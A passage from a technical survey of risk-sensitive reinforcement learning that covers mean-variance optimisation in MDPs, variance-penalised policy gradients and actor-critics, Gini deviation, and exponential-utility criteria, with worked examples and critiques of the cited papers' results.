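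The difficulty is now to choose y. Xia (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance*, developed a form of policy iteration that improves the policy at every step but, like the algorithm for the total return, can stop at a local optimum. Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, find the global optimum for long-run average reward by ruling out whole ranges of means:

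1. Start with all the values between the smallest and the largest reward as candidates for the mean of the best policy.
2. Set y to the midpoint of the highest remaining interval and solve the ordinary MDP for that y.
3. Find the distance between y and the mean of the resulting policy. Delete every candidate within that distance of y, on both sides.
4. Keep the policy if its true score, m − λ Var[R], is the best so far. Stop when no candidates remain.

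Deleting candidates in the third step is safe because a policy's score in the MDP for y is its true score minus λ(m − y)², where m is the policy's mean. If another policy's mean is at least as close to y as that of the highest-scoring policy, its deduction is no larger. Since its score in this MDP is no higher, its true score cannot be higher either.

For the machine with λ = 0.1, the algorithm starts with the candidates from 0 to 13 and y = 6.5. The rewards 13, 3 and 0 become 8.775, 1.775 and −4.225. Planned replacement at the second stage is best, with mean 11 and true score 9.4. Its mean is 4.5 away from y, so the algorithm deletes everything from 2 to 11. The next y is 12, the midpoint of the upper interval. The same policy is best again, and the algorithm deletes everything from 11 to 13. Only the interval from 0 to 2 remains, with y = 1. Because y is so low, the high reward of normal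 operation incurs a large penalty, and the best policy now replaces the machine at the first stage of wear. Its mean is still far above 2, so the algorithm deletes the remaining candidates. Planned replacement at the second stage is therefore the global optimum.

Xia and Ma also give a shortcut that would have made the last step unnecessary. Variance is never negative, so no policy can score more than its mean. Once the algorithm has found a score of 9.4, it can ignore all means below 9.4.

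In the worst case, with N deterministic policies, the algorithm has to solve 2N + 1 ordinary MDPs, and N grows exponentially with the number of states. It needed far fewer in an inventory problem with room for four units, 120 policies and λ = 10, where it found the best policy, with a score of −4.50, after six MDPs. The older local method could also stop at policies scoring −5.38 or −6.38. Larger warehouses and larger values of λ produced more local optima. The rewards in this experiment were expected costs given the stock and the order, so the penalty did not cover the randomness of demand within a period.

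An approximate answer takes less computation than the worst case. If the values of y lie on a grid with spacing h, one of them is within h/2 of the best policy's mean reward. The policy that scores highest for that y has a true score at most λh²/4 below the optimum. For the machine, with λ = 0.1 and a spacing of 0.1, the error is at most 0.00025, and about 130 values of y cover the whole range.

### Standing in for return variance

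Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, call per-step variance "reward volatility" and prove that it limits the variance of the discounted return:

Var[G] ≤ Var[R] / (1 − γ)²

The proof uses the fact that (1 − γ)G is a weighted average of the rewards in a run, with weights (1 − γ)γᵗ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared distance between this average and m is at most the weighted average of the rewards' squared distances from m. Averaging over runs then shows that (1 − γ)² Var[G] is at most the per-step variance.

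With γ = 0.9, the bound is 100 times the per-step variance. The single coin reaches it, since its return is 0 or 20. With a new toss at each step, the return variance is only 5.26, and with alternation it is zero. For independent tosses, the bound becomes looser as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 200 times the actual variance.

The bound also shows how to convert λ into a weight on per-step variance. When the per-step objective uses the weight λ/(1 − γ), dividing it by 1 − γ gives a lower bound on E[G] − λ Var[G]. Maximising the per-step objective therefore maximises this lower bound. At γ = 0.99, a weight of 0.01 on return variance becomes a weight of 1 on per-step variance. This substitute is reasonable when the rewards in a run tend to be high or low together, as with the single coin, because the lower bound is then close to the original objective.

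Per-step variance is a poor substitute for the variance of the return when rewards offset each other or arrive in lumps. Suppose an agent can collect a guaranteed reward of 10 at every tenth step and gets 0 otherwise. The return has no variance, but the mean reward per step is 1 and the per-step variance is 9. With λ above 1/9, the agent would score higher by refusing the 10s altogether, so the per-step penalty can also lead an agent to decline reward, even when that reward carries no risk.

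For some tasks, per-step variance is the better measure in its own right. A bank that checks its positions every day cares about daily losses even if gains offset them by the end of the year. Bisi and colleagues give an example of two routes, both with certain returns. The rewards on one route swing about ten times as much as those on the other, and its return is very slightly higher. An agent that penalises return variance takes the route with larger swings at any λ, while one that penalises per-step variance takes the other route once λ is large enough.

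They also tested the substitution in a simulated portfolio, where an investor divides money between a safe liquid asset and assets that are locked in for a fixed time and may default. In this task, policies trained with the per-step penalty achieved almost the same trade-offs between expected return and return variance as policies trained on return variance directly, and better trade-offs between expected return and per-step variance.

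## Learning a variance-penalised policy from experience

The algorithms described so far require known transition probabilities and rewards, but a learning agent has only the runs it has made. In a large problem it also cannot list every state, so it adjusts a policy with a limited number of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Policy gradient methods use sampled runs to estimate how the objective changes with each parameter, then adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that improves it. A single run gives an unbiased estimate of this change, one that is right on average, for the expected return but not for the variance of the return. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) introduced a method that handles this problem, and much of the later work is aimed at improving it.

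### The gradient of the variance

Write θ for the parameters of the policy. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so for any function f of the return,

∇E[f(G)] = Σ f(G) ∇P(run) = E[f(G) z], where z = ∇ ln P(run)

The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and transition probabilities, which do not. So z is just the sum of ∇ ln π(a|s) over the steps of the run, and the agent can compute it without knowing how the environment works. Setting f(G) = G gives the gradient of the mean, and f(G) = G² gives the gradient of the second moment. Since Var[G] = E[G²] − E[G]²,

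∇Var[G] = E[G² z] − 2 E[G] E[G z]

The agent can estimate the first term from one run, but the second term is a product of two averages. If the agent uses the same run for both factors, its estimate is G × Gz, which averages to E[G² z] rather than E[G] E[G z].

The error can reverse the sign of the estimated gradient. Suppose the agent makes one choice, between an action that gives a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its only parameter is p, the probability that it gambles. The variance is 2p − p² and its slope in p is 2 − 2p, so gambling more often always raises the variance. Here E[G² z] is 2, and the single-run estimate averages 2 − 2 × 2 = −2 whatever p is. An agent that used this estimate to reduce the variance would gamble more often and so increase it.

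Double sampling solves the problem by running the same policy twice independently and multiplying the return from one run by the Gz from the other. In episodic tasks, the agent can run each policy twice, but every update then uses twice as much data. Tamar and colleagues instead have the agent keep a running estimate of its average return.

### Three updates after each run

Their agent maximises expected return subject to a limit c on the variance. It turns the limit into a penalty on the excess, E[G] − λ max(0, Var[G] − c)², and after each run it makes three updates:

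m ← m + η (G − m)

v ← v + η (G² − m² − v)

θ ← θ + η′ [G − w (G² − 2mG)] z, where w = 2λ max(0, v − c)

The first update moves m, the running estimate of the mean return, part of the way towards the latest return. The second updates v, the estimate of the variance, in a similar way. The third changes the policy, using m in place of the unknown E[G]. While v is below the limit, w is zero and the third update is the ordinary policy gradient. When v is above the limit, w is the weight on the variance.

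The square bracket determines how strongly the agent reinforces the actions of the run. With a limit of 20, m = 10, v = 30 and λ = 0.01, for example, w is 0.2 and the bracket is 5G − 0.2G². It peaks at 31.25 for a return of 12.5, falls to zero for a return of 25, the same as for a return of 0, and is −30 for a return of 30. Only differences in the bracket between runs matter, because z averages zero. The agent therefore learns to avoid very lucky runs as well as unlucky ones, which is how the declined-reward problem appears in learning.

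In this two-timescale method, the step sizes η and η′ both shrink over time, but η′ has to shrink faster. For example, they could be k^(−0.6) and 1/k after k runs. The policy eventually changes so slowly that m and v track it as if it were fixed.

Under these conditions and some smoothness assumptions, Tamar and colleagues prove that the gradient of the penalised objective goes to zero with probability 1 and that the policy settles at a local optimum. They could hardly have proved much more, because the underlying problem is NP-hard. But the theorem does not cover how long this takes or how good the local optimum is. For a fixed λ, the variance can also end up somewhat above the limit, since the penalty for small violations is tiny. The optimum is also only local among the policies that the parameters can express, so a policy that does not take the running total as an input cannot learn to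 use it.

A local optimum can be very bad. Tamar and colleagues describe a task in which the agent chooses twice between a reward of 1 and a reward of −1. The best policy is to choose 1 both times, for a total of 2 with no variance. Suppose the agent has an ordinary variance penalty with λ = 1 and starts by choosing 1 with probability 0.2 at each step. If p is the probability of choosing 1, each step's reward has mean 2p − 1 and variance 4p(1 − p), so the slope of the penalised score is 8p − 2, or −0.4 at the start. Raising p would at first increase the penalty faster than the mean, so gradient ascent lowers p to zero, and the agent ends with a total of −2 in every run, the worst possible result.

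### The portfolio test

Tamar and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated portfolio much like the one Bisi and colleagues used later, with a liquid asset and a locked-in one that may default. The liquid asset pays fixed interest, while the locked-in asset's rate switches at random between a high and a low value. At each step the investor chooses whether to put a fixed share of the portfolio into the locked-in asset. The reward is the logarithm of the return, so that rewards add up over time.

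Three policies were trained, each on a different criterion. The first maximised the expected total, and it was risky and earned the most. The second, with the variance limited to 20, earned less. The third maximised the Sharpe ratio, here the mean total divided by its standard deviation, and almost never bought the risky asset.

Tamar and colleagues call this last result interesting, leave it unexplained, and suggest that other risk measures might be more prudent. A likely reason for the result is that the ratio grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. An investment with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 has a ratio of 10, while one with mean 5 and standard deviation 2 has a ratio of 2.5. Investors usually subtract the safe interest rate from the mean before dividing, which would bring the safe asset's numerator close to zero, but this experiment skips that step.

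The evidence is three curves from one deliberately simple market. They show that the algorithm can find more cautious policies when the objective penalises variance, but not how close those policies are to the best available.

### Forerunners and repairs

Learners of this kind are older than the 2012 algorithm. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Variance Penalized Markov Decision Problems* (Sato and Kobayashi, 2001) uses what Gosavi (2009) describes as a policy gradient approach. *TD Algorithm for the Variance of Return and Mean-Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Sato, Kimura and Kobayashi, 2001) presents a gradient method for the variance-penalised objective and a temporal-difference (TD) algorithm for the variance. TD learning corrects a prediction after every step by comparing it with the next prediction, so the agent does not have to wait for the end of the run.

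A policy that learns alongside such predictions is called an actor, and the predictions are its critic. *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, by Prashanth L.A. and Ghavamzadeh (2016), gives actor-critic algorithms for both discounted and average rewards. An earlier version from 2013 also learned λ, on a third and still slower timescale, so it had three step sizes to tune against one another.

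Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, set out to remove the separate timescales. They replaced the awkward square using x² = max over y of (2xy − y²), which is the minimum-over-y identity for the variance in another form. The agent then maximises over θ and y together, and for a fixed y no product of averages remains:

y ← y + η (2G + 1/λ − 2y)

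θ ← θ + η′ (2yG − G²) z

The best y for a given policy is E[G] + 1/(2λ). If we write y as m + 1/(2λ), the first line becomes the 2012 running average, and the second becomes the 2012 policy update for a plain penalty, divided by λ. The computation is therefore almost the same, but y is now a variable in an optimisation problem instead of an estimate that has to track the mean return as the policy changes. This allows constant step sizes and a bound on the error after a finite number of runs. The bound is for reaching a local optimum, as before.

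Neither version reduces the noise in G², where one unusually large return can outweigh many ordinary runs. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2020) avoids this problem by penalising the variance of the per-step reward instead, as an upper bound on the return variance. Like Xia and Yu's algorithm for the total return, its algorithm alternates between setting y to the current mean, here the mean reward per step, and finding the best policy for that y. The second step solves an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λr² + 2λry.

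In the machine-replacement problem with λ = 0.1, an owner who starts by always waiting for a failure has y = 11.14. The rewards 13, 3 and 0 become 25.07, 8.79 and 0. Waiting now averages 21.49 per period and planned replacement at the second stage of wear averages 21.81, so the owner switches. In the next round y is 11 and planned replacement is still best, so the algorithm stops, in this case at the global optimum.

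Zhang and colleagues prove that no round lowers the true score, although the method can still stop at a local optimum. The method's main advantage is that any standard learning algorithm can carry out the second step, including those that reuse old data. Reusing old runs is difficult when the penalty is on the total return, because the agent must reweight each run by a product of probability ratios, one for every step. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in a 100-step run, that run's weight is about 13,800. In simulated robot tasks, a version built on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, had a better risk-adjusted score than plain TD3 and earlier mean-variance methods.

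Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021) went back to the return variance in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, adding a second critic to estimate it. This critic learns from a version of Sobel's recursion whose first term is the average squared TD error. They compared the method with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, on three simulated robots. The variance of its score was lower than PPO's by 93% for HalfCheetah, 39% for Hopper and 24% for Walker2d, but its mean score was also lower, by 12%, 16% and 14%.

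However, the gradient formula behind these results is incomplete. As in Sobel's recursion, the first term depends on expected returns that change with the policy. The proof omits this effect because it treats an average over next states as if there were only one next state. In the earlier example, a coin leads either to a reward of 5 or to a choice between a certain 3 and an even gamble on 4 or 6. With λ = 3, the formula compares only the scores at the choice, 2 for the gamble and 3 for the certain reward, so following it always makes the certain reward more likely. Following the true gradient from the start makes the gamble more likely once its probability exceeds 1/12. The algorithm did reduce the measured variance, but this doesn't show that it increases the objective it is meant to maximise.

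Another repair replaces the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent runs. With a variance penalty, the reward scale affects the gradients as well as the choice of λ. If rewards are ten times as large, the gradient of the mean grows tenfold and that of the variance a hundredfold. The Gini deviation avoids this problem because it is in the same units as the reward. Luo and colleagues brought it into reinforcement learning in 2023, and Luo and Delage (2026) list it among the commonly used risk measures in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. The even chance of 11 or 0 has a Gini deviation of 2.75, so an agent prefers a certain 5 once λ exceeds 0.5/2.75, or about 0.18. This threshold stays the same if all payments are multiplied by 100.

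Another advantage of the Gini deviation is that, with λ up to 1, penalising it gives the agent no reason to decline a reward. The mean minus the Gini deviation equals the expected value of the lower of two independent returns, and extra reward in some runs can never reduce that value.

### Two learners from 2026

The second critic is one more thing to train, and its errors feed into the policy. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, do without it. They state the usual objective, E[G] − λ Var[G], but estimate the penalty from the agent's own value estimates Q(s,a). One version measures how much each estimate has wandered during learning. The other keeps ten extra tables of estimates, lets each learn from a random half of the steps, and measures how much they disagree. In the simpler of their two algorithms, the agent then moves Q(s,a) towards

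r + γ max over a′ of [Q(s′,a′) − λ σ̂(s′,a′)]

where σ̂ is the measured spread, capped at a maximum.

The recursion does not optimise the stated objective, because it would deduct the variance of the return again at every step even if σ̂ measured it exactly. Suppose a gamble with variance 1 lies ten steps ahead and discounting is negligible. The variance of the return is 1 at each of those ten steps, so the agent deducts 10λ where the objective deducts λ, and the penalty grows with the distance to the gamble.

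σ̂ measures how uncertain an estimate is, not the variance of the return. For example, the average of n fair coin tosses, scored 0 or 1, has variance 0.25/n, which shrinks as n grows, while the variance of each toss stays at 0.25. With the decreasing step sizes that the convergence theorem assumes, the ten tables should all settle on the same values, and the penalty would then fall to zero. The theorem requires only that σ̂ be bounded, which a fixed table of arbitrary numbers would also satisfy. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may not match those for the true variance.

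The method did reduce the measured variance in their tests. In a grid world with noisy rewards in the middle, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to about 500 at λ = 0.1, with a similar mean. They also built a simulator of superconductor manufacturing from 58,240 sensor readings, adding noise that grows near the limits of the heater settings. There, λ = 0.01 cut the standard deviation of the return from 6.78 to 2.52 and lowered the mean from 58.84 to 56.59. At λ = 1 the standard deviation rose again to 4.16, although a larger penalty on return variance should not increase the variance at the optimum. In both tests the agent can avoid the places where the noise occurs, and unsettled estimates are a reasonable guide to them. The method looks more like a useful rule of thumb for avoiding noisy regions than a way to maximise a mean-variance score.

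Kang and Kwon (2026), in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, compare a variance penalty with other criteria in offline learning, where the agent has a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot try anything new. Their critic learns a distribution of returns for each action. The agent generates several candidate actions and picks the one whose distribution scores best. The methods in the table below differ only in the scoring rule. CVaR is the average of the worst outcomes, and the entropic rule is based on exponential utility. The table gives success rates in per cent on three maze tasks and, in brackets, the critic's estimate of the return variance relative to the plain mean.

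| Scoring rule | Humanoid, large maze | Ant, maze with teleporters | Ant, large maze, exploratory data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77 (1.00) | 38 (1.00) | 84 (1.00) |
| CVaR | 83 (0.95) | 54 (1.08) | 2 (0.87) |
| Entropic | 79 (0.97) | 44 (0.93) | 86 (0.72) |
| Mean-variance | 80 (0.94) | 46 (0.90) | 85 (0.77) |
| Kang and Kwon's rule | 87 (0.93) | 71 (0.62) | 93 (0.66) |

The variance penalty outperforms the plain mean on all three tasks, by 3, 8 and 1 percentage points, and its results are always close to those of the entropic rule. CVaR does better on two tasks but very poorly on the third. Kang and Kwon's own rule does best on all three, even though they tuned the other risk criteria separately for each task and kept their own setting nearly constant. Their rule gives more weight to lower returns. At that setting, it is approximately the expected value of the lowest of three independent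 returns. The Gini deviation is closely related but uses two returns.

These results are weaker evidence about risk than they appear to be. The bracketed variances are the critic's predictions, not the spread of returns in actual runs. Each rule also considers only returns from the current state onward, so the mean-variance agent recomputes its plan at every step rather than maximising its score from the start. And since the reward in these mazes comes from reaching the goal, caution would probably add little to the success rate if the expected return were estimated perfectly. The gains more likely come from steering the agent away from actions that the recorded data made look better than they were.

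## Exponential utility as a substitute for the variance penalty

A penalty on return variance forces the agent to track its running total, and sometimes makes it decline a free reward. Exponential utility is an older way to express caution in an MDP, and it has neither defect. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the expected return with

U(G) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βG)]

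When β is positive, e^(−βG) is large for bad returns and close to zero for good ones, so bad returns dominate the average. The logarithm converts this average back into units of reward, giving the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed return that the agent values exactly as much as the random one. For the even chance of 11 or 0 and β = 0.1, the average of e^(−βG) is 0.666 and the certainty equivalent is 4.06. The agent would rather have a guaranteed 5 than the gamble, although the gamble's mean is 5.5. As β approaches zero, the certainty equivalent approaches the mean, and as β grows, it approaches the worst possible return. A negative β makes the agent seek risk, and some methods for training language models use this.

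### A recursion without the running total

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If the agent receives r now and G′ from the next state on, without discounting, then e^(−β(r + G′)) = e^(−βr) × e^(−βG′). Write Z(s) for the lowest average of e^(−βG) that the agent can achieve from state s. Lower is better here, because of the minus sign in U. Then

Z(s) = min over a of e^(−βr(s,a)) Σ P(s′|s,a) Z(s′)

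This is a Bellman equation in which the reward multiplies the future instead of being added to it. In units of reward, with v(s) = −(1/β) ln Z(s), it becomes

v(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) − (1/β) ln Σ P(s′|s,a) e^(−βv(s′))]

The ordinary Bellman equation has the expected value of the next state where this one has its certainty equivalent.

A reward C that the agent has already collected multiplies the expected exponential utility of every option by the same factor, e^(−βC), so it cannot change which option is best. Equivalently, adding C to every outcome adds C to the certainty equivalent. Howard and Matheson started from this property. Only linear and exponential utilities have it, which limits what dynamic programming can optimise without a larger state. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) illustrates the property with an agent that may stop at any step and take the value of its position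 as a sure payment. The agent's decision does not depend on what it has earned so far.

The recursion for exponential utility is monotone, unlike Sobel's recursion for the variance, so policy iteration works. In the earlier choice between a certain 3 and an even gamble on 4 or 6, the variance-penalised agent's preference depended on where it started. An agent with exponential utility prefers the gamble from either starting point at any β, because both 4 and 6 exceed 3. Finding its best policy over a fixed number of steps takes about as much computation as maximising expected return, whereas the corresponding problem with a limit on return variance is NP-hard.

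For processes that never end, Howard and Matheson maximise the certainty equivalent per step, again by policy iteration. If a separate fair coin toss sets each step's reward to 0 or 2, the certainty equivalent at β = 0.1 is 0.95 per step, compared with a mean of 1, and 9.50 over ten steps. The ten-step figure falls to 5.66 if a single toss sets all ten rewards to 0 or all ten to 2, and rises to 10 if the rewards alternate between 0 and 2. The per-step variance is the same in all three cases.

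### The link to variance

For small β, the exponential is approximately 1 − βG + β²G²/2, with average 1 − βE[G] + β²E[G²]/2. Since ln(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2, the logarithm of this average is, to second order in β,

−βE[G] + (β²/2)(E[G²] − E[G]²)

Dividing by −β gives

U(G) ≈ E[G] − (β/2) Var[G]

A small β thus acts like a variance penalty with λ = β/2. The variance-penalised agent switched from the gamble to the certain 5 at λ = 0.0165, so an agent with exponential utility should switch near β = 0.0331, which is close to the exact threshold of 0.0332.

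The approximation fails when β is too large for the spread of returns. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) introduces risk aversion with a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Its mean is 50 and its variance is 47,500. At β = 0.01, the approximation gives a certainty equivalent of −187.5, which implies that the agent would pay to avoid a lottery that cannot lose money. The exact certainty equivalent is 5.13. The two values differ because exponential utility depends on the whole distribution, and the variance here comes from a rare gain.

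The exact criterion also always increases with the return. If one policy earns at least as much as another in every run, and more in some, its average of e^(−βG) is lower and its certainty equivalent is higher. An agent with exponential utility therefore never declines a reward it can take without losing another. In the two-step example where the agent could decline a second reward of 1, a variance penalty with λ = 3 made it better to decline after a lucky start. With the matching β = 6, always taking the reward is worth 1.12, while declining it after a lucky start is worth 1.

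White's objection about mixtures does not apply to exponential utility either. The average of e^(−βG) under a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of its values under each policy, so an agent that is indifferent between the policies is also indifferent to mixing them.

### A worst case with a price

Exponential utility also describes an agent that distrusts its own model of the world. To see this, we need a measure of how far one probability distribution, Q, departs from another, P. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

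KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)]

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that is impossible under P. If P is the true distribution of runs, then for β > 0

U(G) = min over Q of { E_Q[G] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) }

where E_Q is the average under Q. It is as if an opponent could worsen the odds, but had to compensate the agent at a price of 1/β per unit of divergence. A more risk-averse agent is one that expects cheaper tampering.

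The proof is short. Let Z be the average of e^(−βG) under P, and define a tilted distribution Q*(x) = P(x) e^(−βG(x))/Z, which shifts probability towards bad runs. Then ln(Q/P) = ln(Q/Q*) − βG − ln Z. Averaging under Q, dividing by β and rearranging gives

E_Q[G] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) = −(1/β) ln Z + (1/β) KL(Q‖Q*)

The first term on the right is U(G). The second is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Q = Q*.

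For the even chance of 11 or 0 with β = 0.1, the opponent lowers the probability of 11 from 50% to 25%. This reduces the mean to 2.75, and adding the compensation of 1.31 gives 4.06 again. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give a similar formula for a wider family of risk measures, each with its own measure of divergence. In an MDP, the opponent can change the transition probabilities at every step, so the Bellman equation becomes that of a game against nature, as the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* point out.

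### Caution that fades with time

Discounting complicates matters. If the return from the next state on is worth γG′ today, its factor in the product is e^(−βγG′), which is the exponential for an agent with risk aversion γβ. The recursion becomes

Z(s; β) = min over a of e^(−βr(s,a)) Σ P(s′|s,a) Z(s′; γβ)

To compute its values at risk aversion β, the agent needs those at γβ, which depend on those at γ²β, and so on. After t steps the effective risk aversion is βγᵗ, which halves about every seven steps when γ = 0.9. It falls because discounting shrinks the stakes of later gambles, and exponential utility is nearly risk-neutral towards small gambles.

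Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the best policy may therefore change with time. In his example, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz retell, the agent chooses between two gambles at every second step, with γ = 0.5. The bold gamble is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. The cautious one is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. With β = 1, the cautious gamble is better at the first choice, with a certainty equivalent of 1.10 against 0.68. By the second choice, risk aversion has dropped to 0.25, and the bold gamble is better, at 1.52 against 1.26. The best plan is to choose the cautious gamble once and the bold one every time after that. The state therefore has to include the time, but still not the running total. The plan is also time-inconsistent, because an agent starting at the second choice with β = 1 would choose the cautious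 gamble again.

This problem is manageable when the transition probabilities are known. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) computes policies that change only during the first N steps and come as close to the optimum as desired. N grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy. At γ = 0.9, each tenfold reduction in the error eventually adds about 22 steps.

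### Porteus's fixed risk aversion

Porteus (1975), in *On the Optimality of Structured Policies in Countable Stage Decision Processes*, gave conditions for a stationary policy, one that uses the same rule at every step, to be optimal in a discounted problem with constant risk aversion. His recursion keeps β fixed and discounts the certainty equivalent itself:

v(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) − (γ/β) ln Σ P(s′|s,a) e^(−βv(s′))]

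As in the standard problem, this equation has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it. But the equation corresponds to a different objective, which depends on more than the distribution of returns. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, and that a payment of either 11 or 0, with equal probability, arrives in two steps. The payment is worth 3.39 if the agent learns the amount after one step and 3.29 if it learns the amount only on payment, although the distribution of returns is the same in both cases.

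In Jaquette's example, Porteus's agent picks the cautious gamble every time, and its discounted return has a certainty equivalent of 1.53, against 1.64 for the best plan. Always picking the cautious gamble is still the better of the two stationary policies, but *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* gives a case where Porteus's recursion selects the worse one. In that case, one action gives 0 and then an even chance of 4 or 0, while the other gives ½ and then 4 with probability ¼. With a risk parameter of 1, the recursion selects the second action at every γ. Under exponential utility of the whole return, the first action is better when γ is close to 1. Most of the run then takes place after risk aversion has faded, and the first action has the higher mean (2 per round against 1.5). The loss in certainty equivalent grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

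A more favourable result holds for tasks that end. If rewards are non-negative and every stationary policy eventually reaches an end state, the optimal values of the two criteria differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K bounds the expected length of a run. However, these values are averages of exponentials and lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is only useful if runs are much shorter than 1/(1 − γ) steps.

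The same paper builds two versions of Q-learning on Porteus's recursion. Q-learning estimates the value Q(s,a) of each action in each state from single transitions, without a model of the environment. The difficulty here is that the average over next states is inside a logarithm, and the logarithm of one sample is a biased estimate of the logarithm of an average. One version avoids this by storing x(s,a), an estimate of e^(−(β/γ)Q(s,a)), and updating it after each transition:

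x(s,a) ← x(s,a) + η [e^(−βr/γ) (min over a′ of x(s′,a′))^γ − x(s,a)]

The average is now outermost, so a single next state gives an unbiased estimate. The other version stores Q itself and a faster running average of the exponentials inside the logarithm, much as Tamar and colleagues' agent kept a running average of its return. Both versions converge with probability 1 to the solution of Porteus's equation.

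Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, add a rate of convergence. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error shrinks as 1/√n after n steps, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. This holds even when the data come from one continuing stream of experience. They also tested the algorithms on a grid where the shortest route runs beside a cliff, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 30 for a fall. The agent slips with probability 0.02 next to the cliff, 0.8 in the middle row and 0 in the top row. Ordinary Q-learning took the shortest route, while both new algorithms moved away from the cliff at β = 10. The version that stores x was more consistent across ten repetitions. The test confirms that Porteus's criterion can produce cautious behaviour, but the grid is tiny and β = 10 is extreme for these rewards.

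### Choosing β

As Prashanth L.A. and Fu argued, β is harder to set from experience than a limit on variance. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* gives an example of how badly intuition can fail. A safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state with a reward of −10 per step forever, a discounted loss of 100 at γ = 0.9. Expected return slightly favours the risky action, but with β = 0.1 in Porteus's recursion, the risky action is worth −47.6 and the safe one 0.

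With the same β, a 1% chance of losing 100 has an exact certainty equivalent of −54, while the variance approximation gives about −6. The value of the gamble on 11 or 0 fell much less, from 5.5 to 4.06. The KL identity explains the difference, because the tilted distribution raises the probability of losing 100 from 1% to 99.6%.

Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, propose a rule for setting β. Train a risk-neutral policy, estimate the mean and variance of its return, and choose a number ρ between 0 and 1. Then set

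β = ρ × |mean| / variance

At ρ = 1, the second-order penalty is half the size of the mean. The rule adjusts β to the reward scale, so multiplying all rewards by 100 divides β by 100. Rare disasters can still have unexpected effects, so Jonnalagadda and colleagues also check the size of the next two terms of the expansion. In their portfolio experiment, however, they chose β by trying several values on a validation year.

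### Exponentials in practice

A computer cannot store very large or very small exponentials. With β = 1, a return of 1,000 gives e^(−1000), or about 10^(−434), which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. A return of −1,000 gives a number too large to represent. Better arithmetic does not solve the further problem of sampling. In the example with the 1% disaster, that outcome accounts for 99.6% of the average exponential, yet a sample of 100 transitions misses it 37% of the time.

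*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) addresses the numerical problems of working with exponentials. Its critic is a neural network that outputs the exponent instead of the exponential. Training still compares exponentials, so the gradient contains the factor e^x(e^x − e^y), where x is the network's output and y its target. Granados and Pacheco factor out the larger of the two exponentials, which leaves a factor between −1 and 1, and then normalise and clip the part they factored out. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, an agent whose network predicted the exponential itself learned an optimal policy for only one of four values of β. With the new critic, the agent succeeded for all four.

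They also tested the method on three simulated robots, adding zero-mean noise to the reward in one region of each environment. The agent learned to avoid these regions and did far better than an earlier actor-critic for exponential utility. Its final performance was about the same as that of Zhang, Liu and Whiteson's per-step variance method, and better on Ant, the most complex robot. These results show that training is stable, but the tasks are a weak test of the criterion because an agent that penalises per-step variance has the same reason to avoid the noise. Clipping might also weaken the influence of rare disasters, whose exponentials are the largest. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their remedies may not be enough in every setting and that β still needs tuning for each task.

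Jonnalagadda and colleagues use the KL identity to remove the logarithm. Any distribution Q in the identity gives a bound on the certainty equivalent, so their critic learns a model of the next state and uses it as Q. The bound is exact only for the tilted distribution Q*, but they train the model to match the observed transitions, so it approaches P instead. They note that the critic then reduces to ordinary TD learning with an extra term for the entropy of the next state. When β > 0 stands for risk aversion, that term adds γ/β times the entropy to the reward, so an agent meant to avoid risk would receive a bonus for unpredictable transitions.

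This makes their experiments hard to interpret. In a cliff-walking task, the risk-averse agent stayed furthest from the edge and took 17 steps on average, against 15.45 for the risk-neutral agent and 15 for the risk-seeking one. But the transitions in this task are deterministic, so the only entropy comes from the agent's own random actions, and a bonus for acting randomly could also drive an agent away from the cliff.

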